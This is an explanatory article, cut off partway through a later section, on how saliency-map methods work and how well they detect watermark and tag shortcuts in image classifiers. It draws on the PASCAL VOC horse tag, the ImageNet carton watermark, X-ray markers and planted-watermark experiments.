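# Can saliency maps detect spurious correlations such as watermarks in training data?

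## What a saliency map computes and what counts as detecting a shortcut

A saliency map estimates how much each pixel mattered to one prediction by an image classifier. Researchers often recommend these maps for catching classifiers that get the right answers for the wrong reason.

If every cat photograph in a training set has a watermark in the lower left corner and no dog photograph has one, a program trained to tell cats from dogs can reach high accuracy by recognizing the watermark and learning very little about cats. Tests on photographs from the same collection will not reveal this, because those cats carry the watermark too, but the program will label a cat without the watermark as a dog. *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency*, an interactive article from Google's PAIR research group, demonstrates this failure with such a classifier. The classifier does about as well as a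 normal one when the test cats have watermarks, but labels almost every image a dog when they don't.

An artifact is the visible or invisible mark that carries the misleading signal, such as a watermark, a hospital tag on an X-ray, a blurred background, or a photographer's tag on pictures of horses. A shortcut, or spurious correlation, is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, distinguishes the two terms. A spurious correlation is in the data, and it becomes a shortcut once a model bases its decisions on it. Many people use both terms for the feature itself, which is fine as long as a third term, reliance, describes the model's behavior. Reliance is the degree to which a model's predictions change when someone adds or removes the artifact,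 so a model may not rely on watermarks even if the dataset is full of them.

The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world from those that arise in collecting the data. Waterbirds spend more time near water than landbirds do, so that correlation exists in the world. If only the waterbird pictures have a photographer's signature, the correlation comes from who took the pictures. Watermarks are usually of this second kind, so there is no reason to expect the correlation to hold in pictures from other sources.

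A model can rely on the watermark instead of the cat because training rewards correct labels, however the model reaches them. The survey adds that models tend towards features that are easier to learn or less noisy than the intended ones, and a watermark, unlike a cat, has the same shape in every picture. Accuracy on held-out data (examples kept back from training) does not reveal the problem. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a text classifier that separated newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% held-out accuracy, partly by using the word "Posting". That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

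### How each method scores a pixel

An attribution method takes a model, an image and a class and produces a saliency map. We write x for the image, xᵢ for the value of one pixel and S(x) for the score the model gives the class. The methods differ in how they use S to compute a number for each pixel.

Occlusion scores a region by how much the classifier's output drops when the region is covered, S(x) − S(x with the region covered), so it needs no gradients. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across an image and recorded the classifier's output at every position. In one of their pictures, the probability of "pomeranian" fell when the square hid the dog's face, and the top answer became "tennis ball" if the ball was still in view. The model has to run once for every position, which is slow on a fine grid. A fine grid can also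 miss a watermark. Google PAIR found that occlusion stopped highlighting the watermark corner at higher resolution, because the method covers only one box at a time and the rest of the watermark was presumably still enough for the model.

The plain gradient uses a derivative in place of the square. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, scored each pixel by |∂S/∂xᵢ|, taking the largest value over the colour channels. A high score means that a tiny change to the pixel would change the class score a lot. One backward pass through the network produces the whole map. The squared gradient, (∂S/∂xᵢ)², exaggerates the difference between strong and weak pixels. Both versions discard the sign, which is reasonable for photographs. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, point out that a dark ball on a bright background and a white ball on a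 dark one would produce gradients of opposite sign, even though both are balls.

Gradient maps are speckled. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that this happens because the derivative fluctuates sharply with very small changes to the image, and they showed such fluctuations between two images that no person could tell apart. Their method, SmoothGrad, makes n copies of the image, adds random noise to each, and averages the n resulting gradient maps. The maps looked best with noise of 10 to 20% of the pixel range and changed little beyond 50 copies.

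Even when averaged over a small neighbourhood, a gradient describes only how the output changes near the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2, so the input matters, but the function is flat at x = 2 and the gradient there is zero. The same could happen with a watermark. If a faint trace of the mark is enough to produce the prediction, small changes to a clearly legible mark don't affect the output, and the gradient on the mark may be near zero even though the prediction depends on it.

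Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, avoids this by starting from a baseline image r, usually all black, and adding up the gradients along the straight line from r to x:

(xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(r + α(x − r))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores of all the pixels then sum to S(x) − S(r), a property they call completeness.

SHAP comes from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a payout among players who contributed to it jointly. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat input features as the players. Let v(T) be the output one would expect from the model knowing only the features in a set T, with t members out of M in total. Then feature i gets

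φᵢ = Σ over all T without i of [t!(M − t − 1)!/M!] × [v(T with i) − v(T)]

This value is the average change in the expected output when feature i is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the features. It can't be computed exactly for an image, because a picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000! orders. Practical versions therefore use samples and typically assume that features are independent.

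Integrated Gradients and Shapley values are both principled methods, but they can credit the same inputs differently. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between them "somewhat subjective" and give the example of min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of zero and inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because only x₁ limits the output along the straight path from the baseline to the inputs. Shapley values split the credit equally.

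To compute a LIME map, Ribeiro and colleagues cut the image into superpixels (contiguous patches of similar pixels), grey out random subsets of them, and run the model on each altered copy. They then fit a small linear model that predicts the output from which patches remained, giving more weight to copies close to the original. Each patch's score is its coefficient in the linear model. They note that this method cannot explain why a model labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", because no patch is responsible for the prediction.

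Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) begins with the output score and divides it up on the way back to the pixels. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, require each layer to hand on the total it received. In the basic rule, a unit k with relevance Rₖ passes to each of its inputs i the amount

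Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

where a is an input's activation and w the weight of its connection. Positive relevance counts for the class and negative relevance against it. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints that several algorithms can satisfy, so "an LRP map" is not fully specified until someone names the rules. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of tissue images, used one rule for the final layers and another for the convolutional ones. Sundararajan and colleagues raise a further objection: two networks with identical outputs on every input can get different LRP maps. Reliance depends on outputs alone, so those two networks rely on the watermark to exactly the same degree.

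*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) computes a saliency map from the network's last convolutional layer instead of from the pixels. That layer consists of feature maps Aᵏ, each a coarse grid recording where the network detected some pattern. The method averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get a weight αₖ, and the saliency map is max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ). In the networks tested in the paper, the grid has 14 by 14 cells. Software then stretches it over the image, so a small watermark appears as a blob that includes much of its surroundings. The max(0, ·) step sets negative values to zero, which removes evidence against the class. If a watermark raises the score for "cat" and lowers it for "dog", the "dog" map of a watermarked dog photo may not show the watermark, and an inspector would need to compute the "cat" map to see it.

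Deconvolution and guided backpropagation differ from the ordinary gradient only in how they pass a signal back through ReLU units, which most image networks contain and which replace negative values with zero. The ordinary gradient passes back through a ReLU if the unit was active when the network processed the image. Deconvolution, which Zeiler and Fergus used to project internal activity back to the pixels, passes the signal wherever the signal itself is positive, whether or not the unit was active. Guided backpropagation, which *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced, passes the signal only where both conditions hold. The resulting maps are crisp, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that they look nearly identical for different classes. A map that shows the same watermark for "cat" and for "dog" is little help in working out which class the watermark favours.

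### Pixel values and baselines

Many disagreements between these methods come down to whether the formula multiplies by the pixel's value or compares the pixel with some reference. This is easy to see with a linear classifier, where S(x) is a weighted sum of pixel values plus a constant.

This example uses one pixel in the watermark corner, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white). If the watermark is white, the pixel is 1 in marked images and 0.2 in the others, and the model gives it a weight of +2 for "cat". If the watermark is black, the pixel is 0 in marked images and 0.8 in the others, and the weight is −2. Half of the training images are marked, so the pixel's average brightness is 0.6 in the white case and 0.4 in the black case. The scores below are calculated from the formulas.

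| Method | Score in a linear model | White mark present | White mark missing | Black mark present | Black mark missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | size of the weight | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients from black; LRP, leaving the constant aside | weight × value | 2 | 0.4 | 0 | −1.6 |
| SHAP, with independent pixels | weight × (value − average) | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Occlusion or LIME with mid-grey filling | weight × (value − 0.5) | 1 | −0.6 | 1 | −0.6 |

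The model depends equally on the white mark and the black mark, but Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives the black mark a score of zero. This would happen with any network, because the factor (xᵢ − rᵢ) is zero for black pixels. Smilkov and colleagues make the same point with a black ball on a white background, which such a map will never highlight. Which pixels score zero also depends on how the images are preprocessed. Simonyan and colleagues fed their network images centred on zero, and in that case multiplying by the input gives a score of zero to pixels of average brightness instead of black ones.

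The plain gradient gives the same score whether or not the mark is there. In a linear model it must, because the gradient is the weight, which does not depend on the image. SmoothGrad does the same because it averages gradients without multiplying them by pixel values. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation do not multiply by pixel values either. Grad-CAM multiplies by activations inside the network, so its score depends on how strongly the network responded to a pattern, regardless of the pattern's colour.

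Smilkov and colleagues note that multiplication can also carry a sharp edge from the photograph into the final map, even if the underlying gradients have none. Watermarks are mostly sharp edges, so a watermark may be legible on such a map because of the photograph rather than the gradients.

### Confirming, discovering and clearing

Detecting a watermark with a saliency map could mean at least three things, and a method might do one but not the others.

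Confirming a shortcut means checking for an artifact that the person reading the maps already knows about or suspects. For example, someone who has noticed that the cat pictures come from one website, and knows which corner contains the site's logo, can check whether the maps highlight that corner. They can choose suitable images, and if a few maps show nothing there, they can look at more. The danger is that a map may highlight the corner even though the model doesn't use it.

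To discover a shortcut, someone who does not know about the artifact and is not looking for it has to notice it in the maps. Ribeiro and colleagues argue for explanations with the example of a patient ID that happens to correlate with a diagnosis. Any doctor who sees "patient ID" in a list of reasons will object. Pixels have no such labels, so the reader has to recognize a bright smudge in a corner as a watermark and think it odd enough to pursue. The result therefore depends on the reader as much as on the method.

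Clearing a model means concluding that it has no shortcut. This is by far the hardest task, because the conclusion covers every artifact and every image the model might be given, while an inspector sees a limited number of maps. Maps that highlight nothing but the animals would support the conclusion only if maps reliably highlight a shortcut when one exists.

A map can look good without showing whether the model relies on a shortcut. Smilkov and colleagues, who had no ground truth to compare with, judged maps partly by visual coherence, such as whether the highlights fell on the object rather than the background. That is sensible for comparing methods on a trusted model, but on the watermark model it would penalize a map that correctly highlights the watermark. More generally, Sundararajan and colleagues could not devise an empirical test that separated a misbehaving model from a misbehaving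 attribution method. A highlighted corner may mean that the model uses the corner, or that the method is wrong about the model.

### Misses, false alarms and the intervention test

To tell those apart, one has to know before looking at the map whether the artifact is in the image and whether the model relies on it, which gives four possible combinations.

| | Model relies on the watermark | Model does not rely on it |
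|---|---|---|
| Watermark in the image | The map should highlight it. If it does not, that is a miss. | The map should leave it alone. If it highlights it, that is a false alarm. |
| Watermark not in the image | The missing mark may decide the prediction, though there is no mark to highlight. | There is nothing to find, and a bright corner is noise. |

The lower left cell, an unmarked cat that the model classifies as a dog, is hard to score because the label results from the mark's absence. Google PAIR would expect a faithful map to highlight the empty corner anyway, so a dark corner would also count as a miss. Someone else might reasonably say that a map can only score what is in the image. The methods also differ in the linear example, where the plain gradient is as high as it is for a marked image but SHAP turns negative. Any reported miss rate should therefore specify whether it includes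 unmarked images.

"Highlight" also needs a definition. An experimenter might measure what share of the map's brightest pixels falls inside the watermark's rectangle. If the rectangle covers 2% of the image, about 2% of those pixels would fall there by chance, so the experimenter has to decide how far above 2% the share must be to count as a highlight.

Whether the model relies on the watermark is a question that one can answer without any saliency map, using an intervention test. Take an image, add the artifact or remove it, leave everything else alone, and measure the change in the prediction:

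change = S(image with the artifact) − S(same image without it)

The result of this test, averaged over many images, directly measures reliance. One can also count how often the answer changes from "dog" to "cat". Occlusion is a cruder version of the test that covers each location in turn with a grey square, regardless of what is there.

The test works best when researchers plant the watermark themselves. They can then choose the contamination share, the fraction of a class's training images that carry the watermark, and train several models that differ only in this respect. In a confounded model's training data, the watermark is associated with one class. In a balanced model's data, it is equally common in all classes, and in a clean model's data, it is absent. Saliency maps of the confounded model can reveal misses, while maps of the other two can reveal false alarms, provided that an intervention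 test confirms that the watermark doesn't affect those two models' predictions.

That check is worth doing even for the balanced model, because a feature that is independent of the label can still help a model cancel noise in another feature. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. Suppose glare brightens the animal's fur and the corner of the picture by the same amount. A model that subtracts the corner's brightness estimates the fur's colour better, so editing the corner will change its predictions, even though the corner on its own carries no information about cats or dogs.

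In an intervention test, the score may drop simply because the altered image is unlike anything in the network's training data, a weakness that Sundararajan and colleagues describe for pixel-altering evaluations in general. Erasing a watermark, for example, can leave a smear, and the smear may cause the drop. Pasting in a different mark of the same size is a reasonable control. A background blur is harder to remove than a corner logo because it requires reconstructing sharp detail that the photo didn't capture.

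The larger limitation is that someone has to know what to add or remove. This is easy with a planted watermark, which is why the test can supply the ground truth in experiments. A team with an unfamiliar dataset and no suspected shortcut doesn't know what to test, and people most often use saliency maps in that situation.

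## Watermarks and tags that saliency maps helped to find in real datasets

The best-known example is in the horse photographs of PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 pictures that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers on 20 kinds of object. The organizers gathered the pictures automatically from Flickr, and *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that the horse pictures very often had a copyright watermark. A watermark or source tag appears at the bottom or bottom left of about a fifth of them (15 to 20%, according to *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables* (2024)). The tag is plainly visible but apparently went unnoticed for years.

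### The tag on the horse pictures

In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) wanted to know how much two kinds of classifier use an object's surroundings, such as the water around a boat, and were not looking for watermarks. One classifier was a deep neural network trained first on ImageNet and then on PASCAL VOC, a much smaller photo collection. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that describes small patches of an image as numbers, pools them into one long list and applies a linear classifier to it.

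The deep network was much better overall, with a mean average precision of 72% against 60%. Average precision measures how well a model ranks pictures that contain an object above those that don't. The deep network led by 74% to 50% on sheep, but the two models were almost level on horses, at 81.6% and 80.5%. The close result on horses looks suspicious in hindsight, but horses could also have been easy to recognize.

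The LRP maps suggested another reason. On one horse picture, the deep network's map marked the horse. The Fisher vector map put almost all its relevance in the bottom left corner, where the researchers found a copyright tag when they looked closely. The average map over a random sample of horse pictures was bright in the same corner.

The investigators found this artifact without having one in mind. But they were studying context, so they were already paying attention to relevance outside the object, and they could compare the map with another model's map of the same picture. A team with a single model and no particular question would lack both advantages.

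To check the finding, Bach and colleagues removed the tag and computed the maps again. The Fisher vector map changed completely, while the deep network's hardly changed. This is limited evidence, because they reported a change in the map but didn't report measuring the change in the prediction. Losing a large positive patch from the map doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier's output fell. It would in the basic form of LRP, where the pixel scores sum to the output, but the variant they used for the Fisher vector maps adds a large constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by numbers near zero, and they acknowledge that it doesn't preserve the sum.

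In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) edited the tag out of a horse picture. The Fisher vector classifier then no longer detected a horse, while the deep network's prediction stayed virtually the same. The Fisher vector classifier correctly found no horse in a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, but it detected one after the researchers pasted the tag onto the picture.

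The two edits are much more convincing together than either would be alone. A smear left by erasing the tag might explain the result for the horse, but it is hard to see how it could explain the result for the car. The deep network is also a useful comparison, because the tag had little effect on its predictions and was mostly not highlighted in its maps. In this case, LRP highlighted the tag mainly for the model that relied on it.

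Lapuschkin and colleagues call this kind of behavior "Clever Hans", after a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. They suggest two reasons why only one of the models relied on the tag. The Fisher vector classifier computes separate numbers for each region of a picture, so a tag that always appears in the same corner gets its own inputs. The deep network had already learned from ImageNet classes such as "zebra" and "sorrel", a type of horse, so the tag was less useful to it.

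These demonstrations don't measure how much of the 80.5% depended on the tag, because they use individual pictures and about four fifths of the horse pictures have no tag. Many of the untagged pictures come from show-jumping events. Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered the maps with a procedure called SpRAy and found that the classifier also used hurdles and riders. Relying on those cues would also mislead the classifier on a picture of a horse standing in a field, but they are unrelated to the watermark.

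Later researchers sometimes treated the map as sufficient proof. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) reports a range of LRP maps for a tagged horse picture, computed from VGG16, a deep network, trained on PASCAL VOC. The tag still had high relevance in the 5th-percentile map, which keeps a pixel bright only if nearly all the maps agree on it. The paper concludes that this confirmed the Clever Hans effect in that network. But agreement among LRP maps only rules out some kinds of noise. If LRP assigns too much relevance to sharp lettering, all the maps may share that error. Erasing the tag from a few dozen pictures and recording the scores would have been a worthwhile test, since the deep network in the 2019 study was indifferent to the same tag.

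### The Chinese watermark in ImageNet

ImageNet has 1,000 classes and more than a million training pictures, so nobody can inspect a map for each picture. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) computed LRP maps for VGG16, used SpRAy to group similar maps within each class, and then manually examined the groups that stood apart from the rest. Unlike Bach and colleagues, they set out to find artifacts, though not any particular one.

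In the class "carton" (cardboard boxes), researchers found a group of pictures with a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle. Many of these pictures also had a mark in Latin letters at the bottom right, from the trading site Alibaba. Researchers found possible spurious features in other classes too, including a watermark in the bottom left corner of some garbage truck pictures.

To test the candidate artifacts, the researchers cut each one out of a picture and pasted it onto every validation picture from a subset of 100 classes. They compared two versions of the network, each given ten further rounds of training. One was trained on the original pictures, and the other on pictures from all classes with the artifact added at random, so that it no longer indicated any one class. If the first version relied on the artifact, it should lose accuracy on the altered pictures, and the second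 should lose less.

| Artifact found with the clustered maps | Result of pasting it onto every validation picture |
|---|---|
| Chinese characters, "carton" | The version with ordinary training did clearly worse than the version that had learned to ignore the mark |
| Alibaba mark, "carton" | Weak effect on both versions |
| Corner watermark, "garbage truck" | Slight effect on both versions |
| Puzzle-piece pattern, "jigsaw puzzle" | Accuracy collapsed with ordinary training, and recovered to about 50% in the other version |

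The Chinese watermark passed the test. The Alibaba mark probably had little effect, both because it appears in too many classes to be a good clue to any of them and because of where it sits in the image. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) points out that ImageNet pictures are usually cropped to the center, which cuts off web addresses and timestamps in the bottom right corner. An artifact that is common in a dataset can therefore be mostly absent from the images the model receives.

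The garbage truck result is harder to interpret. The maps gave the watermark high relevance in many pictures, but pasting it onto other pictures had only a small effect, which Anders and colleagues call "somewhat surprising". The watermark may be a false alarm. But the test measured accuracy, and the mark could raise the "garbage truck" score on a picture of a goldfish without raising it above the "goldfish" score. A better way to distinguish these possibilities would be to measure how the garbage truck score changes when the mark is removed from pictures of trucks and when it is added to other pictures.

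In the jigsaw example, the network certainly relied on the puzzle-piece pattern, but it may have been right to, because interlocking pieces distinguish a jigsaw puzzle of a panda from an ordinary picture of one. An intervention test cannot show whether a network should rely on a feature. Anders and colleagues accept this and say that the final decision needs human judgment.

### Which other classes react to the watermark

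Once people knew about the Chinese watermark, they could study it without saliency maps. According to *Mark My Words* (Bykov, Müller and Höhne, 2023), *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) added transparent Chinese watermarks to the ImageNet validation pictures and found that performance dropped by 10.6% on average. Bykov and colleagues then asked which classes were responsible for the drop.

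They took 998 ImageNet pictures and made copies with a random string of seven characters at a random position, using Chinese, Latin, Hindi or numeric characters. They had started with 1,000 pictures and dropped two that already contained Chinese watermarks. They ran the originals and the copies through 20 networks that had trained on ImageNet, and calculated for each class

A = probability that a random marked picture scores higher for the class than a random unmarked one

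A is 1 if every marked picture outscores every unmarked one, 0 if the reverse is true, and 0.5 if the mark makes no difference. This measure is fairly demanding because scores for "broom" vary a great deal between pictures, so A can approach 1 only if the mark shifts the score by more than the pictures usually differ.

The Chinese characters had much larger effects than the other scripts. The classes whose scores rose most with Latin, Hindi and numeric marks were ones where text belongs, such as "web site" and "book jacket". With Chinese marks, they included "carton" but also "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", which have no natural connection to writing. Some other classes scored lower when the mark was there. Nearly all the networks had sensitive classes, and GoogLeNet had 285.

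Researchers found one affected class with saliency maps, and many more by pasting the watermark into images. The comparison is not quite fair, because Bykov and colleagues already knew what to paste. Still, it suggests that once a team has found a watermark, it should insert it into a wide range of images instead of reading more maps. Bykov and colleagues attribute the other classes' reactions to spurious correlations in ImageNet, and shops that watermark pictures of cartons may well watermark pictures of brooms. But a class could also react because it shares internal features with "carton". Counting the watermarked training pictures in each class would help settle this.

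Bykov and colleagues also reused an ImageNet network, DenseNet-161, for another task. They kept all but its last layer fixed and trained a new last layer on Caltech-256, a different collection of photographs. Some of the new classes still reacted strongly to Chinese characters. Leaving out the 0.5% of internal features most sensitive to the watermark reduced the problem considerably, and leaving out as many as 10% had no significant effect on accuracy.

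The sensitivity therefore survived this form of fine-tuning, so a team could inherit a watermark shortcut from pictures it never used. This was an easy test, though, because the fixed layers could not change. Retraining the whole network on unmarked pictures might weaken the sensitivity.

### Markings on X-rays

Medical images are the most worrying case because hospitals print text on X-rays and treat different mixes of patients. If one hospital sends many pneumonia cases and another sends few, a model can predict pneumonia quite well by recognizing the hospital. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* reports that models for diagnosing pneumonia or dementia have relied on irrelevant factors such as hospital identifiers and image quality. Bykov and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues in which a pneumonia model used patient information in X-rays.

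Candidate artifacts are easy to find in such data. In *Localized Shortcut Removal* (2022), researchers looked through a set of chest X-rays and saw a lot of text, markers and medical equipment in the corners. They noted that these items may serve as shortcuts only if they correlate with the diagnosis. Even then, a bright corner on a saliency map would be a reason to test whether the model relies on the artifact, but would not establish that it does.

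*Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) describes a test that would work here, using chest X-rays stamped with artificial symbols. For each diagnosis, one test set had its symbol on every X-ray with the condition, and another had it on every X-ray without the condition. A model that relies on the symbol does very well on the first set and very badly on the second. One could run the same test with a hospital's real marker by copying it from one group of patients to the other.

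A saliency map can highlight a corner marker on an X-ray because the marker has a location. But unlike the horse pictures, X-rays can also differ in overall contrast or sharpness depending on a hospital's equipment, and those properties are spread over the entire image. A model that used them to recognize the hospital could produce a map that looks sensible, with relevance all over the lungs. It may still be able to identify the hospital after someone covers every marker.

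### Newer kinds of model

The horse and carton networks learned from labeled pictures. Many current systems learn from pictures with captions, like CLIP and SigLIP, or from pictures alone, like DINOv2, and watermarks can mislead these too. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* found that joint training on images and text lowered reliance on the stamped symbols but did not eliminate it.

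*SwordBench* (2026) is a benchmark for methods that adjust a model's internal representation of an image. It tested CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2 on pictures from ten ImageNet classes overlaid with transparent words, such as "church". To make the models more sensitive, it first trained them on pictures that carried the word for their own class. It then selected the combinations of word and class in which a wrong word significantly reduced accuracy. This shows that such models can be made to depend on a watermark, but gives little evidence of how often they learn to do so from ordinary data. The vulnerable combinations were also selected by measuring accuracy rather than by using saliency maps.

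A model trained on captions may react to "church" because it can, to some extent, read. This would be a weakness, but it differs from learning to associate a meaningless tag with horses. Telling the two apart would require a nonsense word as a control.

### Why the cases give no success rate

People have used saliency maps to discover watermarks they didn't know about, such as the horse tag and the carton watermark. The carton watermark was in a dataset too large to inspect picture by picture, and clustering helped them find it.

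A collection of successes doesn't show how often saliency maps reveal such problems. Suppose 100 teams each have a model that relies on a watermark nobody has noticed, and all of them look at saliency maps. If the maps expose the watermark to five teams, those teams might publish five papers. The other 95 see nothing odd and have nothing to report. A reader who sees the five papers cannot tell whether there were five teams or 100.

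Researchers occasionally discover a shortcut they had missed in the maps. Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected maps of their deep network for all 20 PASCAL VOC classes by hand and overlooked one. The network required square pictures, so they had filled the margins by repeating the border pixels. Airplane pictures usually have sky at the border, and the network had learned to treat a smooth blue margin as evidence of an airplane. They found this later with SpRAy, and the network's output changed strongly when they filled the margins differently.

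In that case the information was in the maps and the people reading them missed it. If maps don't highlight an artifact that the model uses, clustering thousands of them won't help much either, so these misses are even less likely to be noticed. Anders and colleagues checked the 20 ImageNet classes that their method ranked as least suspicious and still found an occasional candidate shortcut. They warn that a low rank does not guarantee that a class is free of shortcuts.

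It also matters who reads the maps, because people who have spent years looking at LRP maps will probably notice a bright corner more readily than a hospital's software team would. Klaus-Robert Müller is an author of the 2015 and 2019 horse papers, the ImageNet study by Anders and colleagues, and *Mark My Words*, and several of his co-authors on the horse papers had helped to invent LRP.

Generalizing from a few maps to the whole model is another weak step. *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) gives an example from a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. In one review, the word "memorable" had a SHAP score of 0.48. Across the dataset, only 3.1% of even more positive words scored at least that high, although someone who saw only that review might expect them all to. A rule that held about 90% of the time had to allow scores from −0.01 to 1, a range so wide that the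 rule is almost useless. Bach and colleagues partly avoided this problem by averaging maps over a sample of horse pictures, and anyone who relies on a single example should do the same.

The saliency maps suggested where to look for spurious correlations, but they did less to prove them. The proof came from editing images of a horse and a car for the horse tag, and from pasting the characters onto other pictures for the carton watermark. The garbage truck watermark looked just as convincing on the maps, but pasting it in had almost no effect. Without that experiment, it could easily have been reported as another spurious correlation that the maps had found.

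It is unclear how much the maps helped people find such tags. Lapuschkin and colleagues concede that a very attentive person might have spotted the horse tag by looking at the photographs alone. Nobody seems to have done so for years, which counts in favor of the maps, but people had little reason to study the corners of horse pictures. A fairer comparison would give one group the maps and another group only the photographs, with the same time and the same instruction to look for anything strange.

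## Experiments with a planted watermark that the model must use

To measure how often saliency maps miss a watermark, researchers need models known to rely on one. Planting a watermark in the training pictures does not guarantee this. Suppose every picture of a tern in a dataset has a watermark and no picture of a crow does. A network can reach perfect accuracy by recognizing the watermark, the birds, or both. If the saliency map does not highlight the watermark, the method may have missed it, or the network may have relied only on the birds, in which case the map is correct.

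This problem has affected published experiments. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues placed dogs on one kind of background and birds on another, and assumed that a correct map would highlight only the background. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), Zhou, Booth and colleagues found that a model trained on those pictures could classify them accurately from the background alone, the animal alone, or both. They add that cutting out a dog does not remove all information about it, because the hole left in the background has the dog's shape.

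### Making the birds useless

Zhou and colleagues solve this by changing the labels. They take pictures of two bird species, keep each picture's label with probability r, and otherwise switch it to the other species. A model that uses only the birds then has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). With r = 0.5, the new labels are random, so even an expert birdwatcher would score about 50%.

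They then add a watermark to every picture whose new label is positive and leave the negative ones unchanged. The watermark now predicts the label perfectly and nothing else does, so a model with 95% accuracy must be using it. Each pair of species had 200 test pictures, and the chance of getting 95% of them right by guessing is less than one in 10⁴³.

The score for a saliency map is the share of its attribution that falls inside the region F that the watermark can affect:

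Attr%(F) = Σ |sᵢ| over pixels in F / Σ |sᵢ| over all pixels

where sᵢ is the map's score for pixel i. If the model uses nothing outside F, this share should be close to 100%.

F has to include every place where a watermark could have been, even if the picture being scored has none there. Suppose positive pictures have a watermark along the top edge and negative ones have it along the bottom edge. A model can recognize a negative picture from its empty top edge. A map that highlights that edge would then be correct, but it would be scored as wrong if F included only the bottom edge. Likewise, if only one class has a watermark, a map of an unmarked picture should highlight the region where the watermark would have been.

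Another way to remove alternative cues is to build the pictures from scratch. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) describes a dataset of circles, squares and triangles on crowded *Where's Waldo?* scenes. Every class has the same range of backgrounds, so only the shape indicates the label. Relabeling has the advantage of working with ordinary photographs.

### The bird experiment

Zhou and colleagues trained ResNet-34, a convolutional network, from random starting weights. To find species that are hard to tell apart, they first trained a network on an existing bird collection and picked the four pairs it confused most. They then gathered 1,200 new pictures of each species from Flickr and altered them in five ways.

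| Manipulation | What it changes | How it could happen by accident |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | Everything outside a central circle | Camera motion or photo editing |
| Brightness | The center, which becomes darker | Time of day or artificial light |
| Hue | The colors in a vertical stripe | Errors in converting color formats |
| Noise | Random pixels in a vertical stripe | Compression or data loss |
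| Watermark | "IMG" and four random digits, placed at random within a rectangle | A photographer's or organization's credit |

The researchers trained 100 models with r = 0.5, each using a random pair of similar species and a random manipulation. About 70% exceeded 95% test accuracy. For these models, the researchers computed saliency maps with five methods: plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and a gradient-based version of SHAP.

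No method consistently put nearly all of its attribution in the right region. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the region covered 40% of the image. Attribution scattered at random would score 40%. MIT News' *How well do explanation methods for machine-learning models work?* reports that most methods barely reached a random baseline of 50% and that some fell below it in certain cases.

SHAP's 69% is a poor result against a target of 100%, but the average pixel inside the region still scored about 3.3 times as high as the average pixel outside, a difference that someone looking for an artifact might well notice. The 69% is also an average over manipulations that SHAP handled well and others that it handled badly, so it is a poor guide to any one of them.

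### Results for the watermark

As a network trains, its accuracy rises from 50% towards 100%, and only the watermark can explain the improvement, so the share of attribution in the rectangle should rise too. This share rose most consistently for SHAP with the watermark. For most combinations of method and manipulation, the trend was slight or noisy, although the networks were relying more and more on the artifact.

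The maps were often better at highlighting a watermark than at highlighting the place where one was missing. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the networks detect the watermark and predict "negative" by default when it is absent. Methods such as LIME have a further difficulty with unmarked pictures, because they can hide a watermark but can't add one. Someone who inspects only maps of unmarked pictures could therefore miss the watermark's role, even though its absence determines every one of those predictions.

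The researchers also varied how visible each artifact was, using font sizes from 7 to 15 pixels for the watermark. SHAP gave larger watermarks more attribution, while the other methods showed no consistent trend. Larger text also fills more of the rectangle, which may explain part of SHAP's increase. Either way, the pattern is unfortunate because people can find large watermarks by looking at the photographs and need the maps most for small ones.

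### When the birds are useful again

In most real datasets, the object also predicts the label. To study this case, Zhou and colleagues trained another 120 models with r between 0.5 and 1, all of which exceeded 95% accuracy. At r = 1 the labels are unchanged, so the model can use either the bird or the artifact, as in an ordinary planting experiment.

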